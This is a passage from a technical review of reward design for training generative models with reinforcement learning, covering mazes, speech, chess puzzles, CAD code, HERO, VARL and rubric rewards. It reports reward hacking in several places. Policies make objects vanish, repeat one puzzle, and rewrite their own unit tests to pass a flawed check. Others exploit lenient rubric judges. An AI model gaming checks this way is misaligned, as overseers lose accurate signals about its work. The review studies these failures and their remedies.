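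Partial credit could not replace the demonstrations. The original model completed only 6.6% of steps before its first error, so most of its videos scored almost zero on precision. Differences in reward may then have come mostly from fidelity, which is perfect in a video where nothing moves.

### Results on other mazes

The researchers used the combined reward on five kinds of maze. Trapfield mazes contain areas that the agent must avoid.

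| Maze | Exact match before | Exact match after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 33.3% | 61.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Irregular, with curved paths | 56.9% | 47.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| 3D | 65.3% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 94.1% | 73.0% |

Exact match fell by nine points on irregular mazes, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all maze types. On regular mazes, the agent reached the goal about as often as before, so training mainly taught it to take the best route.

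The fall in fidelity on Sokoban shows that a reward can include a safeguard but give it too little weight. On the test averages, better exact match and precision add about 0.09 to the reward, while the loss of fidelity subtracts only 0.04. The policy's total reward therefore rose even though the mazes changed much more during the videos. As the paper describes it, the tracker follows only the agent, so a video might earn the path rewards without moving the boxes correctly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues say the drop in fidelity needs further investigation.

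The paper also tested the trained models on mazes with two unfamiliar textures. On 3D mazes, their exact match was 79.2% for both textures, compared with 43.1% and 50.0% for the starting model. On trapfield mazes, their exact match was zero. The paper reports identical results for the trained models on the two textures for every maze type, which may be a mistake in the table.

Robot navigation has no list of correct steps, so the reward measures how closely the generated video resembles a reference video from a robot that a person steered, using features from a frozen vision network. Training roughly halved the original model's errors in the robot's implied position. The paper calls this reward verifiable, although a learned network supplies the features. The reward compares the output with a known answer, as the maze check does and the judge does not.

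### A physical law as the check

Some checks need no reference path because a law of physics constrains the motion. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained a video model on falling, thrown and sliding objects, all of which should have constant acceleration. A network for optical flow estimates φₜ, the movement of each pixel between frame t and the next. The penalty is

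‖φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁‖²

If an object moves 2, 4 and 6 pixels in successive frames, its speed rises steadily and the penalty is zero. If it moves 2, 4 and 9 pixels, the penalty is (9 − 8 + 2)² = 9. This network and the one for the second penalty below are both differentiable, so training can optimize the penalties directly, as DRaFT does with image scores, without comparing groups of samples.

The formula tests only whether acceleration is constant. A ball that accelerates steadily upwards passes, and so does one that never moves. When the researchers used this penalty alone, the generator learned to make objects disappear, since an empty scene has no motion to penalise.

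They prevented this with a second penalty, which they call mass conservation. It compares visual features of each generated frame with those of a simulated video of the same scene. The penalty doesn't measure mass, but an object that vanishes no longer matches the simulation. These are the results on videos similar to the training set:

| Training | Position error | Overlap with true object | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
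| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before these penalties | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Acceleration penalty | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Appearance penalty | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Both penalties | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The run in which objects vanished had the lowest acceleration error and beat the starting model on every measure in the table. A developer who looked only at these averages might have missed the hack. Le and colleagues show the hack in example videos but don't say how often it happened. Acceleration error is also a poor gold measure here because it tests nearly the same property as the reward, although it uses the positions of object masks instead of optical flow.

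With both penalties, the gains carried over to faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training. On these videos, acceleration error fell by 16% and position error by 7%. All the tests used simulated scenes with a fixed camera, and nobody rated how natural the videos looked.

### Accurate speech that sounds flat

A program can check whether generated speech contains the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the program computes the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the transcript into the requested text, divided by the length of that text. The lettering reward for images works in much the same way. The character error rate doesn't measure prosody, the pattern of pitch, rhythm and pauses that makes speech sound natural.

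In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres. They trained it with GRPO on a reward that combined the character error rate with a likelihood score. In a second run, they added a score for similarity to the target speaker's voice.

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model by raising the probability of the preferred recording in each pair relative to the rejected one. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 pairs of new recordings from the current model.

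For the final test, 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two anonymous recordings had more natural pitch and flow. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, which work like Bradley-Terry scores on a larger numerical scale.

| Training | Character error rate | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before these methods | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO on transcription and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
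| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

Training with GRPO on a transcription reward made the speech more accurate but much less natural. The model's Elo rating fell by 396 points, which means that listeners would prefer the original model about 91% of the time. The trained model finished below all eight other systems in the listening test, including three commercial ones, and its pitch varied less than before training. As with the instruction-following models, sparsity can't explain the failure, because this reward was a continuous score.

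The evidence that DPO improved the speech is much weaker. Shin and colleagues write that Elo "rises" to 1096.5 in the first round, but that is below the starting model's 1150. Only the second round beat the starting model, by 40 points. That lead corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, which could be due to chance with roughly 130 votes per system. DPO still avoided the collapse, perhaps because people judged new recordings in every round and the policy had no fixed score to exploit.

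Adding speaker similarity made many recordings run on without ending. Listeners still rated this model above the other GRPO model, probably because they were asked about pitch and flow. The instability may be specific to this setup, since the paper cites earlier systems that combined transcription accuracy with speaker similarity under GRPO, with lower reported error rates.

A learned score for prosody can fail too. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a reward model trained on expert demonstrations led the policy to exaggerate the experts' slow delivery, with too many pauses and drawn-out speech. Older listeners gave this speech some of the lowest ratings in the study. A redesigned reward that also covered pronunciation raised the ratings significantly.

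*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) describes how, in acted speech, rewarding only the words usually gives flat delivery, while rewarding only the style often gets the words wrong. The paper therefore sets the reward to zero whenever the character error rate exceeds a limit.

Other recent systems also reward more than accurate transcription. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) adds terms for diversity, prosody and duration, the last of which penalises recordings of unusual length. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for stressing the intended words. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) trains first on word accuracy and speaker similarity, then adds a learned critic of realism.

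### Chess puzzles that satisfy an engine

Chess engines are far better than people at finding the best move, so they are well suited to checking chess puzzles. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, used them to train a 200-million-parameter model. A position earns a reward of 1 if it is legal and has a unique, counter-intuitive solution, 0 if it is legal but fails either condition, and −2 if it is illegal.

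The solution counts as unique if the best move beats the second-best by at least 0.5 on a scale of winning chances. The test for counter-intuitiveness uses the depth d at which the engine Stockfish first finds the best move. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a later study that reuses the test, gives the score as

0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × c/9

where c is the value of any piece that the move captures. The score must exceed 0.1. A quiet move passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7, and a move that captures a queen, worth 9, needs a depth of at least 13.

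A program computes this score, but its weights come from human judgments. Feng and colleagues chose the weights to separate 39 positions that people find counter-intuitive from 45 that they don't.

The reward was very sparse. After supervised training on 4.4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess, only 0.22% of the model's positions passed. The first reinforcement learning runs still reached an average reward close to 1 after several hundred steps, but the model did this by generating the same puzzle repeatedly, and it later produced mostly illegal positions. As with object counts, the reward scores all valid outputs equally, so it did not discourage repetition.

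Each repair exposed another gap in the reward:

- A larger bonus for randomness prevented the collapse, but the model filled the board with pieces and the reward never rose above zero.
- The researchers then required each new position to differ from earlier ones. The model changed irrelevant pieces and kept the same solution.
- The share of boards with more pieces than a normal chess set exceeded 30%. Giving these boards a reward of zero cut it to about 5%.
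- Some positions gave the defender pointless checks, which made them harder for the engine without making them more interesting.

The final method also compared the solutions of different puzzles, applied a KL penalty and mixed in Lichess puzzles that passed the check. It raised the pass rate to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess data, and the puzzles became more varied. A model that started from random weights never learned to produce a legal position.

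Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, from 0 to 3:

| Source | Realism | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Trained model, selected automatically | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet, selected with help from players | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

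All 40 puzzles had to pass the tests for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness, yet average creativity ratings ranged from 1.70 to 2.48. These tests therefore leave out much of what players value. Puzzles from the trained model scored higher than those from Lichess on everything in the table except realism, on which they scored lowest. Only the booklet scored higher than the chess books on creativity and fun. Experienced players had helped choose the booklet's puzzles, which came from several generation methods, so its ratings don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

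### Drawings and parts that must render

Language models can also write code for vector graphics, which are drawings made of shapes, and for computer-aided design (CAD) models of three-dimensional parts. A program can run the code and inspect the result. *ConCAD* (2026) reports that rewarding only error-free execution pushes the policy towards trivial shapes such as a cube. Rewarding features of the code without running it tends to produce elaborate scripts that fail to run.

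A target shape allows a much stronger check. *CAD-Coder* (2025) measures the distance between the generated shape and the target. Code that fails to run scores 0, a nearly perfect shape scores 1, and a less accurate shape gets partial credit unless its distance exceeds a limit. *ConCAD* uses overlap, the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover. If a bracket fills 40% of the box around it, a solid block the size of the box still scores 0.4 under this rule, but a more faithful shape can score higher, so the block is no longer the best answer.

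Even a perfect overlap doesn't show that the code is well constructed, because two programs can produce the same part and one may be much easier for an engineer to modify. *ConCAD* adds a score for constraints in the code, and *From Intent to Execution* (2025) adds one for agreement with the design intent. In *From Intent to Execution*, code that fails to run receives none of these further rewards.

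For vector graphics, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, give the model a picture and ask for code that reproduces it. They render the code and compare the result with the original, both pixel by pixel and with a learned measure of similarity. They also reward short code. If L is the length of the generated code and L₀ that of the reference, the length reward is

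1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

Code the same length as the reference scores 0.75 for length, and code at most half that length scores 1. An almost empty file therefore gets the maximum length score, and only the image comparison discourages the policy from writing one.

That comparison requires an original picture. When the user supplies only a description, many different drawings could be correct, so there is no single picture to compare the output with. For this task, Rodriguez and colleagues use CLIP to measure how well the image matches the text, and a vision-language model as a judge. *Reason-SVG* (2025) argues that simple rules can't handle so many valid answers, and adds scores for meaning and aesthetic quality to a check that the code is valid.

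## Experiments that combine or repair reward signals

A learned score can distinguish outputs that a check scores the same, but adding it to the reward also adds its errors. Tao and colleagues tested the simplest combination, a weighted sum of the two, on mathematics problems. With the check weighted at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the trained models solved between 60.2% and 61.4% of a set of problems whose answers are hard to check. A model trained on the check alone solved 61.0%, so adding the learned score gave almost no improvement.

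The paper's own method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), reached 73.2% on the same set. It gives every output that passes the check a higher reward than any output that fails, and uses the learned score only to rank outputs within each group.

### Learned scores within each verdict

For each prompt, HERO splits the group into accepted and rejected outputs and rescales the learned scores within each part:

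accepted: r = 1 − β + 2βu

rejected: r = −α + 2αu

where u = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here s is an output's learned score, and "lowest" and "highest" are the lowest and highest scores among outputs in the group with the same verdict. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With α and β at 0.05, accepted outputs receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05.

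Suppose a group has four outputs, the check accepts only A, and the learned scores are 2, 6, 4 and 1:

| Output | Check | Learned score | HERO reward | HERO advantage | Advantage, check alone | Advantage, score alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | accepted | 2 | 0.95 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.65 |
| B | rejected | 6 | 0.05 | −0.46 | −0.58 | +1.43 |
| C | rejected | 4 | 0.01 | −0.56 | −0.58 | +0.39 |
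| D | rejected | 1 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −0.58 | −1.17 |

The learned score alone would push A down and reinforce B. HERO gives A the same advantage as the check does, and it pushes B down less than it pushes D down. If B is a correct answer in a form that the check can't parse, HERO still wrongly pushes it down, but less than the check alone would.

The narrow range does not protect the policy when the check rejects all four outputs. The rewards are then −0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.05. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.65, +1.43, +0.39 and −1.17, the same as in the last column. In an all-rejected group, HERO is therefore the same as training on the learned score alone, whatever the value of α.

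HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the learned scores. In the published formula, the same division cancels this weight. The weight has an effect only if the software applies it after the division. Adding it raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on the 250 hard-to-check problems, a difference that chance could produce.

### Where HERO's lead comes from

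Tao and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, and then trained it with GRPO in groups of eight. The learned score came from AceMath-7B-RM. They repeated the experiment with three sets of 2,000 training problems. The easy-to-check tests were four standard mathematics sets. The hard-to-check tests were the 250 problems above and about 750 textbook questions, on which GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

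| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Learned score | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Check | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Learned score | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Check | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Learned score | 55.1% | 54.0% |
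| Mixed | Check | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. Its best result on the hard-to-check tests was 66.3%, which is 9.2 points higher than training with the check alone and 11.7 points higher than training with the learned score alone.

A poor checker could have made the baseline look weak. The paper is inconsistent about which version of Math-Verify it used, and one version rejected far more correct answers than the other in the researchers' test of graders. But the 66.3% comes from training on problems selected because a sampled solution had already passed the better version, so the checker should reject correct answers less often on those problems than in that test.

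A more revealing comparison replaces the check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to judge whether an answer matches the reference. This judge gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't solve the problem of uniform groups, but it raised the hard-to-check result from 57.1% to 62.5%, closing more than half of the gap to HERO. With mixed training problems, the judge reached 63.3% and HERO 64.1%. A more flexible check therefore provides much of HERO's benefit on these tests. On the easy-to-check tests, however, HERO led the judge by nearly four points after training on easy-to-check problems.

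HERO's advantage was smallest when it trained on hard-to-check problems, where its designers expected it to help most. On the hard-to-check tests, it beat the check by 2.3 points and the learned score by 2.8. The researchers had selected these training problems because a sampled solution failed the check, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check. Either way, the check should often reject every solution in a group, and HERO then reduces to the learned score.

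Ranking the outputs in such a group can reinforce a correct answer that the check rejected, or a solution that went wrong only near the end. It can also reinforce a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the learned score alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. The 53.7% and 55.1% in the table must come from before such a collapse or from a different run.

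The reward model usually ranks outputs well when its ranking can be tested. In a sample of groups containing both accepted and rejected outputs, the median probability that it scored a random accepted output above a random rejected one was 0.92, although the probability was close to chance in 13.7% of groups. The test needs both kinds of output, so it can't be run on groups where every output was rejected, which is where HERO relies on the ranking most.

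Other experiments show limits to how far the main result generalises. After training on easy-to-check problems, OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, scored 2.3 points higher with HERO than with the check on the hard-to-check tests. Making the reward model ten times larger changed Qwen's scores little, from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy-to-check tests and from 73.2% to 71.4% on the 250 hard-to-check problems.

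### A discriminator trained on demonstrations

HERO's reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead train the learned part of the reward alongside the policy. Their method, VARL, uses the reward

r = c × D

where c is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise. D comes from a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability that an output is a demonstration and not the policy's work. The demonstrations are usually human-written examples of the task.

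A perfect discriminator would give an output with a certain feature the value

D = h / (h + m)

where h is the feature's frequency in the demonstrations and m its frequency in the policy's outputs. If 10% of human stories have an ominous tone and 50% of the policy's stories do, an ominous story gets 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If the policy reduces the share to 10%, the value rises to 0.5. The reward for any feature falls as the policy overuses it, which discourages the repetition that fixed scores often produce.

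Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on bug fixing, using 22,000 training examples and unit tests to check the fixes. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and kept the edits close in size to those of human programmers. The model trained only on the tests often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to.

No program can check the quality of a story, so for story writing a language model acted as the judge, comparing each story with a human one. VARL raised the trained model's win rate from 2% to 22%, as measured by a different language model. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the resulting stories were ominous and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

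The third task had a deliberately flawed check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, which contained the tests, unchanged. The reward came from running the model's solution against its own copy of the tests, so it could pass by rewriting them. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained this hack. Training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and left the hack in about 1% of outputs. Training on the flawed check alone led to hacking in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty.

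The KL penalty tested was too weak for its failure to be conclusive. The largest coefficient was 0.01, and a hack gained a full point of reward. At the penalised optimum, these values multiply the reference model's odds of an accepted output over a rejected one by e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty had almost no chance of stopping the hack. A much stronger penalty might have reduced hacking, but it would probably have reduced learning too.

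VARL multiplies the check result c by the discriminator score D so that a solution that exploits the flawed check earns little reward. Suppose D is 0.02 for a hacked solution that passes the check and 0.5 for an honest solution. The sum c + D would give the hack 1.02 and an honest failure 0.5, while the product would give the hack 0.02 and an honest success 0.5. In the researchers' tests, the sum did much worse than the product on the puzzles but about equally well on bug fixing.

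Multiplication still needs honest successes to discourage hacks. In a GRPO group of one hack and seven honest failures, the rewards are 0.02 and seven zeros, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of +2.65. If one of the failures were an honest success instead, the hack's advantage would be −0.27. The model solved about 20% of the puzzles honestly before training, so many groups would have contained such a success. On a task that the policy almost never solves, the same reward could reinforce the hack. VARL also gives every rejected output zero, so a group in which all outputs are rejected still provides no learning signal.

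When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the discriminator read summaries of plot, style and tone instead. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of training two models against each other but didn't remove it.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with a list of specific ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) is among the works that applied rubrics to questions with no single correct answer. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives a general form in which desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is the total absolute weight of the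 desirable criteria met and the undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total absolute weight of all the criteria.

For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for advising a check-up and −2 for inventing a dosage. A response that names the interaction, leaves out the check-up and invents no dosage scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

A rubric can make a sparse reward much denser by giving partial credit for each criterion, with a model rather than a program judging whether it is met. Suppose each of ten equally weighted criteria holds with probability one half, independently of the others. A check that requires all ten accepts one output in 1,024 on average, so 99.6% of groups of four contain no success. If the reward is instead the share of criteria met, all four outputs get the same reward in only 0.8% of groups.

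*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to image generation. For each prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini writes a pool of criteria, selects the ten most important and later judges whether each image meets them. The criteria include object counts and positions, any lettering, and realism. The reward is the share of criteria met. The researchers generated 16 images per prompt and trained on four of them, choosing some for their high rewards and the rest at random.

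They compared several rewards on two image generators built on language models, one with 3.8 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion:

| Reward | GenEval, 3.8B | Counting, 3.8B | GenEval, 0.5B | Counting, 0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 45.6% | 52.4% | 25.0% |
| CLIP | 80.9% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 27.5% |
| HPSv2 | 80.4% | 51.3% | 55.6% | 24.4% |
| UnifiedReward | 80.0% | 41.6% | 57.3% | 26.6% |
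| RubricRL | 84.7% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 24.7% |

The rubric gave the best overall result on both generators, but it didn't improve counting on the smaller one. Feng, Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which miscounted objects, such as overlapping zebras, in poor images. The larger generator drew clearer images, in which the judge counted objects more reliably. A detector-based check can also miscount overlapping animals, but the paper doesn't test one as the reward. It also doesn't measure realism or variety separately from the prompt-following benchmarks, so it can't show whether the rubric protected them.

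### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate two ways a policy can score higher on a rubric without improving. The judge may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still be worse because the rubric omits something.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. These error rates were measured against the judgments of a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

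Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
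| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Most of the late gains with the weaker judge were therefore false. The judge's initial error rate understated the problem, because training concentrated on the criteria that the judge got wrong. The pattern also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, credited points that were only implied, and accepted related statements in place of the required ones. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A criterion that requires one explicit fact should therefore be safer than one that requires several.

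Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They generate responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measure how much less likely those responses are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. The gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs, and stopped shrinking around the time the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score, by contrast, was highest at or near the end of every run.

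This measure can't detect a missing criterion, since it depends on the same rubric. To test for missing criteria, the researchers asked the three panel models to compare responses from the original model and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average changes in their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

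| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubric's weights fit this result. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify facts or confirm that something is absent carried 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the verification and absence criteria. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead, so adding statements tends to raise the score even if some of them are false.

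The study shows that the imbalance and the decline occur together, but not that one causes the other. One could test the cause by training on the same rubrics with more weight on errors and irrelevant material. The models on the panel could share a bias against long answers, and each configuration was trained only once. Still, the same models judged with and without the rubric, so a change of judges can't explain the reversal.

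*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the policy doesn't optimise the same list every time. If the criteria have equal weights and each step keeps the same number, the average reward over many steps is still the score on the full rubric. Dropout may make it harder for the policy to specialise in one faulty criterion, but it can't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) could address missing criteria more directly because it repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a setting for testing repairs. They give the judge a known bias so that they can identify when the policy starts to exploit it.

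### Comparing images in pairs

Rubrics break a judgment into parts, but a model can also judge images as a whole by comparing them. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show every pair of images in a group to a model that picks the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Pref-GRPO replaces image scores with win rates, the share of pairwise comparisons each image wins against others generated from the same prompt. The method is meant to fix a problem the paper calls "illusory advantage", in which GRPO magnifies tiny score differences when it divides by the standard deviation. For example, scores of 6.50, 6.51, 6.52 and 6.53 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The paper argues that win rates solve this problem because they are spread more widely, from near 0 for poor images to near 1 for good ones.

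The division cancels that wider spread too. When the comparisons rank four images consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Every consistently ranked group of four gets these advantages, even if its images are almost identical.

Win rates limit the effect of a single extreme score. In a group of 24, one hugely overestimated image can get an advantage of up to 4.80 with ordinary scores, but at most 1.66 with win rates from a consistent ranking. A flawed image that wins every comparison still gets the largest advantage, so the policy can learn to produce it.

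The experiments used FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 49.2 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rate | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

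The win-rate reward led on every measure, but its lead over UnifiedReward was largest on UniGenBench, at 5.8 points, compared with 3.3 on GenEval and 1.7 on T2I-CompBench. The researchers built UniGenBench themselves and used the same automatic procedure to generate its prompts and the 5,000 training prompts.

The comparison also used different graders. The win rates came from UnifiedReward-Think, which generates reasoning about the images before giving a judgment, while the closest baseline used UnifiedReward to score each image separately. Better judgments could explain much of the improvement. Training on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's separate scores would be a fairer test because it would isolate the effect of ranking.

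Wang, Li and colleagues support their claim about reward hacking mainly with example images. Training on HPS made pictures oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward made them darker, while pictures from the win-rate run looked better. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a group of G images requires G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight and 276 for 24.

### Credit for each denoising step

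TP-GRPO, the method of Tong and colleagues, changes which denoising steps receive credit, whereas the designs so far change how a grader judges a finished output. It keeps the same grader but completes one image from the state before each step and another from the state after it, then uses the difference in their scores as that step's reward. It also identifies turning points, the steps at which the score starts to move in the same direction as the overall change.

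For example, suppose the finished images from successive stages score 20.0, 19.6, 19.7, 20.5 and 20.8. The overall change is positive, but the first step lowers the score. The second step reverses the decline, though it raises the score by only 0.1. TP-GRPO treats this step as a turning point and rewards it with the total gain from there to the end, 20.8 − 19.6 = 1.2, because an early step can set up an improvement that appears only later. However, the step gets the same credit even if the score recovered for unrelated reasons.

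Tong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with TP-GRPO and reran Flow-GRPO on the same hardware. They tested a looser and a stricter definition of a turning point:

| Method | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore | DeQA after lettering training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.3% | 45.5% | 21.44 | 3.83 |
| Flow-GRPO | 96.7% | 95.8% | 24.02 | 3.46 |
| TP-GRPO, looser definition | 97.1% | 97.2% | 24.73 | 3.25 |
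| TP-GRPO, stricter definition | 97.3% | 96.5% | 24.67 | 3.48 |

Final scores on both checks were already close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. The gain on PickScore was larger. In a separate run without a KL penalty, TP-GRPO took about 700 steps to reach a PickScore that took Flow-GRPO about 2,300.

Each training step takes longer in TP-GRPO because every denoising step gets its own reward. For an image with ten denoising steps, finishing the intermediate images adds 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 denoising steps. TP-GRPO still reached higher PickScores than Flow-GRPO in the same training time. Limiting the step rewards to a window of eight steps reduced the computation and improved the results, but a window of four made them much worse.

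Assigning credit more precisely doesn't correct what the grader measures. Training on lettering reduced image quality, as measured by DeQA, under both algorithms, and the looser version of TP-GRPO reduced it most. Step rewards also can't help when a strict check returns zero for every intermediate and final image, because the differences between their scores are then all zero.

### Which faults each design treats

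| Design | Sparse reward | False positives | False negatives | Unmeasured qualities | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HERO | Separates outputs in uniform groups | No correction | Softens the penalty | Only those the learned score captures | One reward-model score per output |
| VARL | No help when every output fails | Lowers the reward if they differ from the demonstrations | No correction | Those visible in the demonstrations | Thousands of demonstrations and a second model to train |
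| Rubric | Gives partial credit | Depends on the judge, and can add more | Can accept varied wording | Only those on the list | Writing rubrics and a judge's verdict on every output |
| Win rates | Little change from a continuous score | Limits the size of one overestimate | No direct correction | Only those the comparison model notices | A comparison for every pair |
| TP-GRPO | Treats terminal rewards, not all-zero ones | No correction | No correction | None | Up to 55 extra denoising steps per ten-step image |

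HERO and VARL both use a check to gate a learned signal. HERO applies the signal to all outputs, so it can still learn when the check rejects every one, at the risk of following the learned score's errors. It suits a reliable check that the policy rarely passes. VARL applies the signal only to accepted outputs, so it can't learn when they are all rejected. Because its discriminator distinguishes good successes from bad ones, VARL is suited to a check that the policy often passes in undesirable ways.

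None of the designs in the table provides new information about whether a particular accepted output is correct. The audits that Moya and colleagues used do, but they require someone to label outputs throughout training. Another option is to add a separate grader for a known gap in quality, as ArtifactReward does for deformed objects, but this doesn't address gaps that nobody has noticed.

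## What developers report from large training runs and released models

Training experiments compare copies of a model that differ mainly in their reward, but developers of the largest models seldom publish such comparisons. One run described in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took 101,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it with another reward would be expensive. Developers' reports can show that a problem occurs in large runs and released products, but rarely which reward caused it, because developers seldom publish their rewards in full and often change the data and several rewards at once. The reports are also selective. Verma (2026) remarks in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the published record is the small fraction of runs that worked.

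### DeepSeek-R1's rewards for reasoning

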